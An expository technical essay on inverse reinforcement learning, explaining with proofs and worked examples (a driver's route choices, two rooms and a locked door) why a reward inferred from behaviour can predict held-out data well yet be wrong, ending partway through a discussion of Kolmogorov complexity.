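# Why good held-out prediction of a demonstrator's behaviour does not show that the inferred reward is accurate

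## What held-out prediction measures

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent being watched is called the demonstrator, and it may be a person, an animal or a machine. The aim is to find a reward function, which assigns each combination of situation and action a number for how much the demonstrator gains from it. Machine-learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long worked on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the two fields reached similar mathematics independently.

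Nobody has a formula for how a good driver weighs travel time against tolls, hills and awkward junctions, but recorded trips reflect that trade-off, so researchers try to infer a reward from them. Without a formula, the inferred reward is hard to check. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that benchmarks often come with a true reward for comparison, whereas the methods are useful precisely where nobody can write the true reward down. Researchers therefore tend to check predictions instead. They set aside part of the demonstrator's behaviour, fit a reward to the rest, and score how well the fitted model predicts the part they set aside. This score, called held-out prediction, is good evidence about how often the demonstrator takes each action under the conditions of the recording, but a reward can get those frequencies right and still be badly wrong.

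### From a reward to a prediction

In a model of a driver crossing a city, the state is the road segment the driver is on, together with the destination. The actions are the turns open at the next junction. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. On a road map the result of an action is almost certain, since turning left puts the car on the left-hand road, but a pilot in gusty wind is less sure where an action will lead. The reward for a segment is usually negative, reflecting the time, money and nuisance of driving it. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. (Route models often set $\gamma = 1$ and stop counting rewards at the destination.) A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

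In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the route choices of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of those counts, with unknown weights.

A reward predicts nothing until someone adds a decision model, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. Perfect optimality is the obvious candidate and it fails at once, because people in the same observed state make different choices and a model that gives a choice zero probability cannot survive seeing it. The usual replacement lets the probability of an action rise exponentially with its long-run value:

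$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ the dynamics, and $Q(s,a)$ the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the softmax rule. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets how consistent the demonstrator is. When $\sigma$ is near zero, the driver always takes the best turn, and when it is very large, all turns become equally likely. If the motorway's long-run value is 2.8 minutes better than the side streets' and $\sigma$ is 2 minutes, the odds of taking the motorway are $\exp(1.4)$, about four to one, so the driver takes it about 80% of the time.

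The solver is the algorithm that computes the policy from the reward. The simplest solver starts from any guess at $Q$ and repeatedly applies the soft Bellman equation. When $\gamma$ is below 1, each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

The word "soft" means that the logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum an ordinary optimiser would use, so a state has a higher value if it offers several good continuations. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Under the soft rule, each route gets a third of the probability. If the driver weighs each turn by the single best route that follows it, the lone route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The same reward therefore yields different predictions under different decision models.

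The softmax rule can be explained in two ways. In the economists' version, the driver always picks the best option, but passing tastes that the analyst cannot observe shift the options' values from one occasion to the next. In the machine-learning version, the driver gets a bonus for keeping the choice random. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, when their scales match, the two versions give the same values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour, so no number of recorded trips could distinguish them.

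### Fitting and scoring

To fit the reward, the analyst writes it as $r_\theta$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation. In practice, one guesses $\theta$, runs the solver to get the policy, computes the likelihood, adjusts $\theta$, and repeats. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as with the taxis, the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the demonstrators' total for that feature minus the expected total under the current model. If the drivers made fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the fit lowers the weight on hard left turns.

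The model is scored on trips that were not used to fit it. Held-out log-likelihood is the average of $\log \pi_{\hat\theta}(a \mid s)$ over held-out actions, or the average log-probability of whole held-out routes. Its negative is the log loss, for which lower is better. Top-1 accuracy is the share of held-out actions that matched the model's most probable action. Route match compares the model's best route with the one the driver took. Ziebart and colleagues tested on 7,403 withheld trips and reported the average share of distance the two routes had in common, the percentage of trips that matched over at least 90% of their length, and the average log-probability. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly, and also measured how much the two routes' road segments overlapped.

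These scores can disagree. For the driver who takes the motorway 80% of the time, models that give the motorway a probability of 70%, 80% or 99% all have a top-1 accuracy of 80%, because each ranks it as the most likely choice. Their log losses (in natural logarithms) are 0.526, 0.500 and 0.929 respectively. The overconfident 99% model does worse than one that gives the motorway a probability of 50%, which has a log loss of 0.693. Barnes and colleagues' results for driving show the same disagreement on real roads. With their own planning method, a reward with a separate parameter for every road segment matched 49.3% of routes perfectly and had a log loss of 26.7, while a neural-network reward matched 46.3% with a log loss of 3.6. Which reward predicts better depends on whether the user wants a single route or a probability.

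### What the log loss contains

Log loss is the most informative of these scores, because it takes in every probability in the policy. Write $\pi$ for the demonstrator's actual policy and $\hat\pi$ for the fitted one. The expected held-out log loss averages $-\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$ over the states the demonstrator visits and the actions the demonstrator takes there. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ inside the average splits it in two:

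$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_s\left[-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The first term is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, the unpredictability that no model can remove, even one that matches the policy exactly. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the fitted one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree in every state the demonstrator visits. For the 80% driver, the entropy is 0.500, and the 70% model adds a divergence of 0.026.

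The analyst rarely knows the entropy, so cannot tell how much of a single model's log loss is misfit. Comparing two models on the same trips makes the losses much easier to interpret, because the entropy cancels. On the taxi data, the soft model averaged a log-probability of −6.85 per route, against −7.91 for the model in which drivers look only at the best continuation. The difference of 1.06 estimates how much closer the soft model came to the drivers' actual distribution over routes.

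More importantly, the reward $r$ does not appear on the right-hand side. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity modelling, makes the same observation about the likelihood used in fitting, which the reward affects only through the policy. Two rewards that imply the same policy therefore get the same expected score, and more data only makes the estimate of that score more precise. Top-1 accuracy and route match are also computed from the model's predictions, so they cannot distinguish the two rewards either.

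Rawat and Rust give a simple case. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it, $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Then $V = 0$ everywhere is a consistent solution, because it gives $Q = \log \pi$, and the exponentials of $Q$ are probabilities that sum to 1, so the logarithm of their sum is 0. The softmax rule gives exactly $\pi$, so the Kullback–Leibler term is zero and no model can have a lower expected log loss. Yet this reward does not depend on travel time or tolls. On a road with no junctions, the driver takes the only option with probability 1, so the reward there is zero however long the road is.

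### What a random hold-out can refute

A random hold-out still catches overfitting, which is a real risk for a model as large as the biggest Google Maps reward, with its 360 million parameters. A model that has memorised the quirks of its training trips will predict new ones badly. The test can also show that the search for $\theta$ stopped at a poor value, since the resulting policy will usually predict worse than one from a better fit.

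Held-out prediction can also be evidence against a whole combination of reward, decision model and solver. The comparison on the taxi data is one example, and Barnes and colleagues give another. They varied how far ahead the modelled driver weighs all possible routes before following the best one. A horizon of ten steps gave the best route accuracy, better than weighing every route to the end. They suggest that people may plan in this mixed way. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the score measures the whole combination, and an improvement in one part can make up for a fault in another.

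A held-out test cannot probe conditions that are the same in the training and test data. Barnes and colleagues divided two weeks of trips by date, so drivers in both halves faced essentially the same road network. Tran and colleagues warn that random splits by trip are often weaker still, because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both sets. Varied destinations help a little, since one reward then has to account for trips to many places. But the dynamics, the available actions and the demonstrator's way of deciding stay the same. If the fitted reward has mistakenly absorbed a feature of any of these, the held-out trips contain the same feature, so the mistake does not make the predictions worse.

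### Accurate for what

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider the set of rewards that would have produced the same observations. If every reward in that set leads to the same answer in the intended application, there is no need to find the true one.

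The least demanding use of an inferred reward is copying behaviour where the analyst observed it. For this use, "accurate" means that the implied policy is right in the states the demonstrator visits, and held-out log loss measures this. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem, but copying does not require them. If the model's expected feature totals match the drivers', it performs as well as the drivers whatever their true weights are, provided that their reward is a weighted sum of those features. Copying may not require inferring a reward at all. Tran and colleagues say that a model fitted directly to the choices may be enough when the only task is next-turn prediction in a stable environment.

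Planning in a new setting requires more than good held-out prediction. Rawat and Rust cite the Danish tax on new cars, which has been so high for so long, and has varied so little, that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a cut would do. Economists instead inferred car owners' preferences under the old tax and computed what those owners would do under other rates. For planning, an inferred reward is accurate if it has low regret, meaning that a policy chosen to maximise it loses little value by the demonstrator's true reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favour a measure of this kind over counting the states where two policies differ, since a mistake in a single state can ruin a task. They also note that computing the loss requires the true reward. The logarithm reward from earlier would do badly here because, if a closure added ten miles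 of junction-free diversion to the motorway route, it would not penalise the extra distance.

The third use is inferring what the demonstrator wants, for instance how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid a toll. This use requires the numbers in the reward to be right relative to one another, and for the right reason. Tran and colleagues imagine a commuter who avoids a tolled road. Dislike of the price would explain this, but so would a school deadline, having no access to a vehicle, not knowing about the road, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other people. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit behaviour produced by any of these six causes, even though only the first is about the price.

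Multiplying the reward and the noise scale by the same positive constant leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, a motorway advantage of 5.6 minutes with $\sigma = 4$ gives the same 80% as 2.8 minutes with $\sigma = 2$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish a driver with strong preferences and noisy choices from one with weaker preferences and less noise. Finding the best route doesn't require the correct scale, because rescaling changes neither the ranking of routes nor the ratio of the time weight to the toll weight. The scale does matter when someone adds the inferred reward to another quantity, such as a second person's reward, because the sum depends on it.

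Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change the predicted behaviour when the process runs forever with discounting, because every long-run value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the softmax rule depends only on differences between actions. On trips that end, the constant can change the predictions, because a fixed penalty per road segment adds up to more on routes with more segments. Ziebart and colleagues' fit included such a penalty, 1.4 seconds per segment, which helped steer the model away from routes made up of many short roads.

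## Proofs that different rewards predict the same behaviour

Rescaling a reward, or adding a constant to it, changes little about the preferences it describes. But rewards that differ in much larger ways can produce the same behaviour, even when the analyst has the right decision model (the soft Bellman equation and the softmax rule), the true dynamics, discount factor and noise scale, a solver that makes no errors, and unlimited recordings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that such an analyst can get the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Prediction is then perfect, and the only open question is which rewards could have produced that policy.

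### More unknowns than observations

Suppose there are $S$ states, with $A$ actions in each. The reward then consists of $S \times A$ unknown numbers. The policy has $A$ probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so the demonstrator's behaviour provides only $S \times (A-1)$ free numbers, which is one too few per state. At a junction with three turns, for instance, the analyst has to infer three rewards from two free probabilities.

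Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state shows what the behaviour does reveal:

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

Differences in long-run value between actions in one state do not determine how good the state is overall, or how much of each difference comes from the next minute rather than the next hour. A driver who usually takes the motorway may enjoy motorway driving, or may dislike it but want to reach the destination.

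Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits. The softmax rule implies $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and substituting the Bellman equation for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The analyst knows everything on the right except $V$. Any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state can replace $V$, and the equation then defines a reward. Adding $\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$ to that reward gives $Q(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The soft maximum of these $Q$ values is $v(s)$ plus $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the summed probabilities, and that logarithm is zero because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation for the new reward, and the softmax rule returns $\pi$. Every choice of $v$ yields a compatible reward, which accounts for the $S$ missing numbers.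 Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving the equivalent result for the economists' model in 2002.

### Shaping

The same freedom can be written as a change to a given reward. Choose a potential $\Phi(s)$, any number for each state, and define

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change to the reward, called shaping, adds a bonus when the demonstrator heads towards a state with a high potential and makes a deduction for it once the demonstrator is there. The proof that behaviour stays the same has four steps.

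1. Guess that the new long-run values are $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$.
2. Subtracting the same number from every action's value in a state lowers the soft maximum by that number, so $\tilde V(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$.
3. Check the guess in the Bellman equation for the new reward. The right-hand side is $\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,[V(s') - \Phi(s')]$. The two discounted sums of $\Phi(s')$ cancel, leaving $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, as guessed. When $\gamma$ is below 1 the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so this is it.
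4. In the softmax rule, $\exp\{-\Phi(s)/\sigma\}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, and cancels. The policy is unchanged.

Shaping therefore lowers each state's value by its potential but leaves the observed behaviour unchanged. It is also the only way to change the reward without changing the policy. If two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the same policy, then writing each in the form that Cao and colleagues derived and subtracting cancels the $\log \pi$ terms, leaving a shaping term with potential $V_2 - V_1$.

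The log-probability reward that Rawat and Rust use as an example is the member of this family with $v = 0$ in every state. It is also the true reward after shaping with the demonstrator's own value function as the potential, which removes all differences in value between states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards myopic because a demonstrator with one would never need to look ahead. They prove that fitting a policy directly to the actions by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning restricted to these rewards. So someone could build a good next-action classifier without considering what the demonstrator wants, take the logarithms of its output probabilities, and present them as an inferred reward with exactly the same held-out score as the classifier.

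### Two states and a door

In a small example, a door connects two rooms, A and B. The discount factor is 0.9 and the noise scale is 1. In A, the reward is 0 for staying and −1 for moving to B. In B, the reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving to A.

Solving the soft Bellman equation gives $V(A) = 9.27$ and $V(B) = 10.85$. In A, staying is worth $0.9 \times 9.27 = 8.34$ and moving is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10.85 = 8.76$. Moving is worth 0.42 more, so the demonstrator moves about 60% of the time. In B, the demonstrator leaves about 8% of the time.

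We can shape this reward with a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B. The reward for staying in A is still 0, and the reward for moving to B becomes $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. The reward for staying in B becomes $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$, and the reward for moving to A becomes $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$. The shaped reward seems to describe somebody who likes entering B, dislikes leaving it, and does not care about staying in either room.

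| | True reward | Shaped reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Move from A to B | −1 | 8 | −0.50 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −2.51 |
| Long-run value of A | 9.27 | 9.27 | 0 |
| Long-run value of B | 10.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Predicted moves from A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted moves from B | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Predicted pushes on the door in A, once locked | 27% | 99.97% | 60% |

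While the door works, no recording of behaviour can distinguish the three rewards. Now suppose someone locks the door from A's side, so that pushing it leads back to A. Both actions in A then lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards differ. Under the true reward, pushing is worse than staying by 1, so the demonstrator pushes 27% of the time. Under the shaped reward, pushing is better by 8, so the predicted rate is 99.97%. Under the log-probability reward, the predicted rate is 60%, the same as before the door was locked.

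A planner that maximises the inferred reward without noise also does badly. Under the true reward, the best plan in A is now to stay, for a total of 0. The shaped and log-probability rewards both rank pushing above staying, so the planner pushes forever and loses 1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10. With the shaped reward, a planner that starts in B will even leave it, because the 8 per step for pushing a door that does not open outweighs the penalty of 10 for leaving. The true value of that plan is −9, compared with 10 for staying in B.

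### When shaping is harmless

A defender of the method can correctly reply that nothing went wrong until the door was locked. If the dynamics and discount stay the same, shaping preserves the ranking of actions in each state, for both an ordinary maximiser and a noisy demonstrator. An analyst who wants a good plan for the unchanged building can therefore use any reward in the family.

A stronger version of the reply relies on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, cited by Cao and colleagues, that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The locked-door example doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem's reward depends on the state the agent actually ends up in, so the agent gets the bonus for arriving in B only if it arrives. When the door is locked, pushing it therefore gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = -1$, and the prediction returns to 27%. The prediction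 in the example is wrong because the bonus was included in the reward for the action itself, weighted by the old probability of arriving.

Making rewards depend on the next state does not solve the problem, because it introduces new unknowns. Skalse and colleagues define a further change, S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their expected value the same. An outcome with probability zero does not affect the expected value, so its reward can be anything. While the door works, "push and remain in A" never happens, so the recordings put no limit on its reward, which the analyst needs to know once the door is locked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier analyses with rewards for states and actions alone miss this part of the ambiguity.

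### States the demonstrator never visits

The recordings constrain the reward even less in states that never appear in them. For tasks of fixed length, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards give the same distribution of recorded behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes to states and actions that cannot occur. A softmax demonstrator gives every action some probability, so with unlimited data the unvisited states are those nobody could have reached from the recorded starting points. For city drivers, this might be a district across a river with no bridge.

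Any reward values for that district fit the data. The ones in the fitted model come from the starting values of the search, a penalty on large weights, or a neural network's extrapolation. Errors in them do no harm to a planner with the same starting points and roads, since it cannot reach the district either. Once a bridge opens, the planner picks the destination with the highest inferred reward, which favours places whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 new locations are all truly worth 0, and the inferred rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking location will then appear to be worth about 3.2, and the planner will give up real reward to get there.

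With finite data, places the demonstrator rarely visits are nearly as unconstrained. For example, a junction might account for one step in 10,000. If drivers always turn left there and the model gives a left turn a probability of 1%, its prediction is about as wrong as it could be, but the error adds only $\log(100)/10{,}000$, or about 0.0005, to the average log loss. A delivery company with a depot at that junction would encounter the error on every trip.

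Even if we could compare the inferred reward directly with the true one, a small average error on the demonstrator's steps would not rule out large errors elsewhere. Suppose that average error is 0.01. If the share of time a planner spends in each situation is at most $k$ times the demonstrator's share, the planner's average error per step is at most $0.01k$. A planner that settles in a situation where the demonstrator spent one step in 10,000 has $k = 10{,}000$, which raises the bound to 100 per step. Low error on the data therefore guarantees low regret only if the planner and the best plan under the true reward both stay in situations the demonstrator often visited.

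*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example of this from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. That model was trained on feedback and did not have to account for a demonstrator's actions. This difference matters because what a demonstrator avoids is also evidence about the reward. If drivers could easily reach a district and almost never went, a reward that predicts their choices well must make going there unattractive overall. But it can do this by combining a large penalty for entering with a large reward for being inside. A planner that starts inside, or finds a new way in that avoids the penalty, will then favour staying.

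### Assumptions that pick one reward

Researchers usually deal with the ambiguity by adding an assumption that leaves only one possible reward. Economists often assume they know the payoff of one action in each state, which Kang calls an anchor action. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies the replacement cost in advance.

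If the anchor action $a_s$ pays 0 in state $s$, the formula for compatible rewards becomes

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\, V(s') - \sigma \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

This supplies the one equation per state that was missing. The resulting system has a unique solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and once $V$ is known, the same formula gives every other reward.

In the two-room example, an analyst might reasonably assume that staying put gives zero reward in either room. The equation then gives $V(A) = 9.27$ and $V(B) = 0.85$, and the remaining rewards are 8 for moving to B and −10 for moving to A. This is exactly the shaped reward in the table, so a standard method returns that seemingly artificial reward when the anchor is right in A and wrong by 1 in B. If the analyst instead assumes zero reward for staying in A and for leaving B, both of which are true, the method recovers the true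 reward, and the fit is perfect in both cases.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it does not limit which policies the model can represent. For any policy that gives every action some probability, some reward fits exactly whatever the anchor payoffs are, so held-out data cannot test the anchor. Yet the choice of anchor moves the prediction for the locked door from 27% to 99.97%, so it is not the harmless choice of units that "normalisation" suggests. An anchor helps only to the extent that the analyst knows the payoff, for example from an invoice.

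Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends on the state alone. The reward is then the same for both actions in a room, so the preference for moving over staying must come entirely from the difference in value between the rooms. In the example, B would have to be worth 0.47 more than A to explain the behaviour in A, but 2.69 more to explain the behaviour in B. No state-only reward fits both, and enough data would show this. Cao and colleagues note that the assumption generally imposes more equations than there are unknowns.

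An inferred reward can also be false and still predict behaviour perfectly. Suppose a demonstrator gains 1 from choosing to go to room B or to stay there, and 0 from choosing room A. Both rooms offer the same options, so they have the same value, and the demonstrator chooses B 73% of the time from either one. A reward of 1.11 for being in B and 0 for being in A, whatever the action, predicts the same 73%. If the door between the rooms is then locked, the true reward predicts that a demonstrator in A will still push on the door 73% of the time, because it gains from the attempt. The state-only reward predicts 50%.

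When the assumption is true, it determines the reward up to a constant only in some environments. Cao and colleagues prove that, for deterministic dynamics, it does so exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some earlier state can lead to either, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. This condition fails if day states always lead to night states and night states always lead to day states. In that case, adding $c$ to every daytime reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night-time reward doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, because the $c$ added each day is cancelled by the discounted $c/\gamma$ subtracted the following night.

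Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a widely used method that trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from a model's. It tries to separate the classifier's score into a state-only reward and a shaping term. Kang finds that, if training succeeds completely, the classifier recovers only the log-probability of each action. The reward remains ambiguous unless it depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the environment is well connected and well covered, and training converges exactly.

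A known deadline also narrows the possibilities, if the reward stays the same over time. At the last step, only immediate rewards matter. In the two-room example, the demonstrator would then try to move from A 27% of the time, the same as with the locked door, and the shaped reward's prediction of 99.97% would be plainly wrong. Behaviour one step earlier shows how much the rooms differ in value. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) consider environments with deterministic dynamics where every situation can be reached from every other. They prove that a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of the possible loops share no common factor above 1. Staying in place is a loop of length one, which is enough to meet this condition, so they advise a neuroscientist designing a maze for mice to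 let the mouse stay where it is.

This positive result can fail when the dynamics are random. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. The demonstrator cannot influence where it goes, so it chooses at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random dynamics when the available actions are varied enough, but the analyst must know what the final state is worth. If a taxi driver wants to finish the shift near home and the analyst assumes that nothing matters after the last fare, the analyst may wrongly infer that the driver likes the roads near home. The true reward must also be constant over time. For rewards that may change over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives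 a formula for those that fit the same behaviour, with one free number for each state at each time before the end, and uses sparsity and low rank to choose among them.

Behaviour can test only some of these assumptions. Any softmax policy is consistent with any assumed anchor payoff, but some are inconsistent with a reward that depends only on the state or stays constant over time. Observing the same demonstrator under sufficiently different dynamics also narrows the set of possible rewards, without requiring an assumed payoff.

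### Reporting every reward that fits

The analyst can keep every compatible reward rather than choose one, and check whether they all imply the same answer to the question at hand, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. In the two-room example, every compatible reward implies the same best plan when the door works. When the door is locked, the advantage of pushing over staying is $-1 + 0.9\,[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)]$, which can be any number, so behaviour alone does not narrow the predicted probability of pushing from the full range of 0% to 100%.

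A modest piece of outside knowledge can help a great deal here. Suppose the analyst knows only that the reward for any single step lies between −1 and 1. This rules out the shaped reward, which includes values of 8 and −10, and the log-probability reward, which includes −2.51. Together, the limits on all four rewards leave a range of 27% to 50% for the probability of pushing the locked door. The analyst still cannot identify the reward, but can now conclude that the demonstrator will push no more than half the time, and can state which assumption that conclusion depends on.

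The set of rewards that predict the same behaviour depends on the decision model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes this set for three models: perfect optimality, the soft model used here, and a model in which the demonstrator chooses noisily now but values actions as if all later choices would be optimal. In all three, the value of each state can be chosen arbitrarily. Perfect optimality allows the widest range of rewards, because each action the demonstrator rejects can have a penalty of any size. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every action optimal. With the soft model and a known noise scale, the frequency of each mistake determines how much worse that action is than the best one, so a constant reward fits only a demonstrator who chooses at random.

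More demonstrators can shrink the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the softmax rule and assumes only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total. Each limit becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and a compatible reward satisfies every constraint. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it makes the set strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends enough time in unexplored situations and has a tight enough limit. However, a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Even when the limits are right, a reward that is equal everywhere satisfies all of them, so a solver set to find any compatible reward may return one that gives good and bad behaviour the same score.

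## Proofs and examples for a wrong model of how people decide

So far the analyst has had the right decision model, or at least a true limit on how badly the demonstrator chooses. With people, the analyst has neither. People put things off, forget, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs, and nobody has a formula for how their wishes lead to their actions. The analyst therefore has to infer both the reward and the decision model from behaviour that depends on both.

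### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who knows the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics exactly, and so predicts behaviour perfectly. They allow the decision model to be any rule $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For simplicity, the demonstrator takes one definite action in each state and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

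Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some decision model $p$ produces that policy from that reward. To prove it, let $p$ be the model that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Shaping a reward preserves the optimal policy while the dynamics stay the same, but the rewards compatible with $\pi$ here can have different optimal policies even under the same dynamics.

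Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the compatible pairs degenerate. The last column applies each pair to a driver who always takes the motorway.

| Pair | Reward | Decision model | The driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | Wants nothing, and takes the motorway anyway |
| Greedy | 1 for the action taken, 0 for any other | Picks the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what happens at every junction |
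| Anti-greedy | −1 for the action taken, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Gets every junction wrong |

A fourth pair is more troubling because it starts from a sensible explanation. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$ and define a reversed decision model $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, which is the same policy $\pi$. So a driver who wants to arrive early and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to arrive late and is equally bad at it.

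Opposite rewards can also fit the same action without such a strange decision model. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds four tens. In practice, watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds would tell most of us which she wants, but only because we already assume a good deal about how people's choices follow from their wishes. An indifferent or reversed decision model fits the new observations too.

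For the same reason, watching the demonstrator in more environments does not help, although it does narrow the ambiguity from shaping. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A reward for smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but anyone who knows about addiction would hesitate to conclude that he values smoking.

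How much could a planner lose by acting on the wrong reward? Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi, R)$ for the regret of the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ when the true reward is $R$. Then, for every $\hat\pi$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

To see why, take the reward $R'$ with the largest gap $M$ in value between its best and worst policies. If $R'$ is the true reward, the planner's loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of $\hat\pi$. If $-R'$ is the true reward, the worst policy under $R'$ becomes the best, and the loss is the value of $\hat\pi$ minus the value of that policy, both measured under $R'$. The two losses add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, $M$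 can be as large as 20, and the planner then cannot rule out a loss of 10. This is a worst case over all allowed rewards, so it does not show how large the loss is likely to be.

### Why simplicity does not select the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an analyst cannot rule out these pairs by preferring simpler explanations, even though most people find the pairs contrived and would expect that preference to exclude them. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

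1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying $p$ to $R$. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
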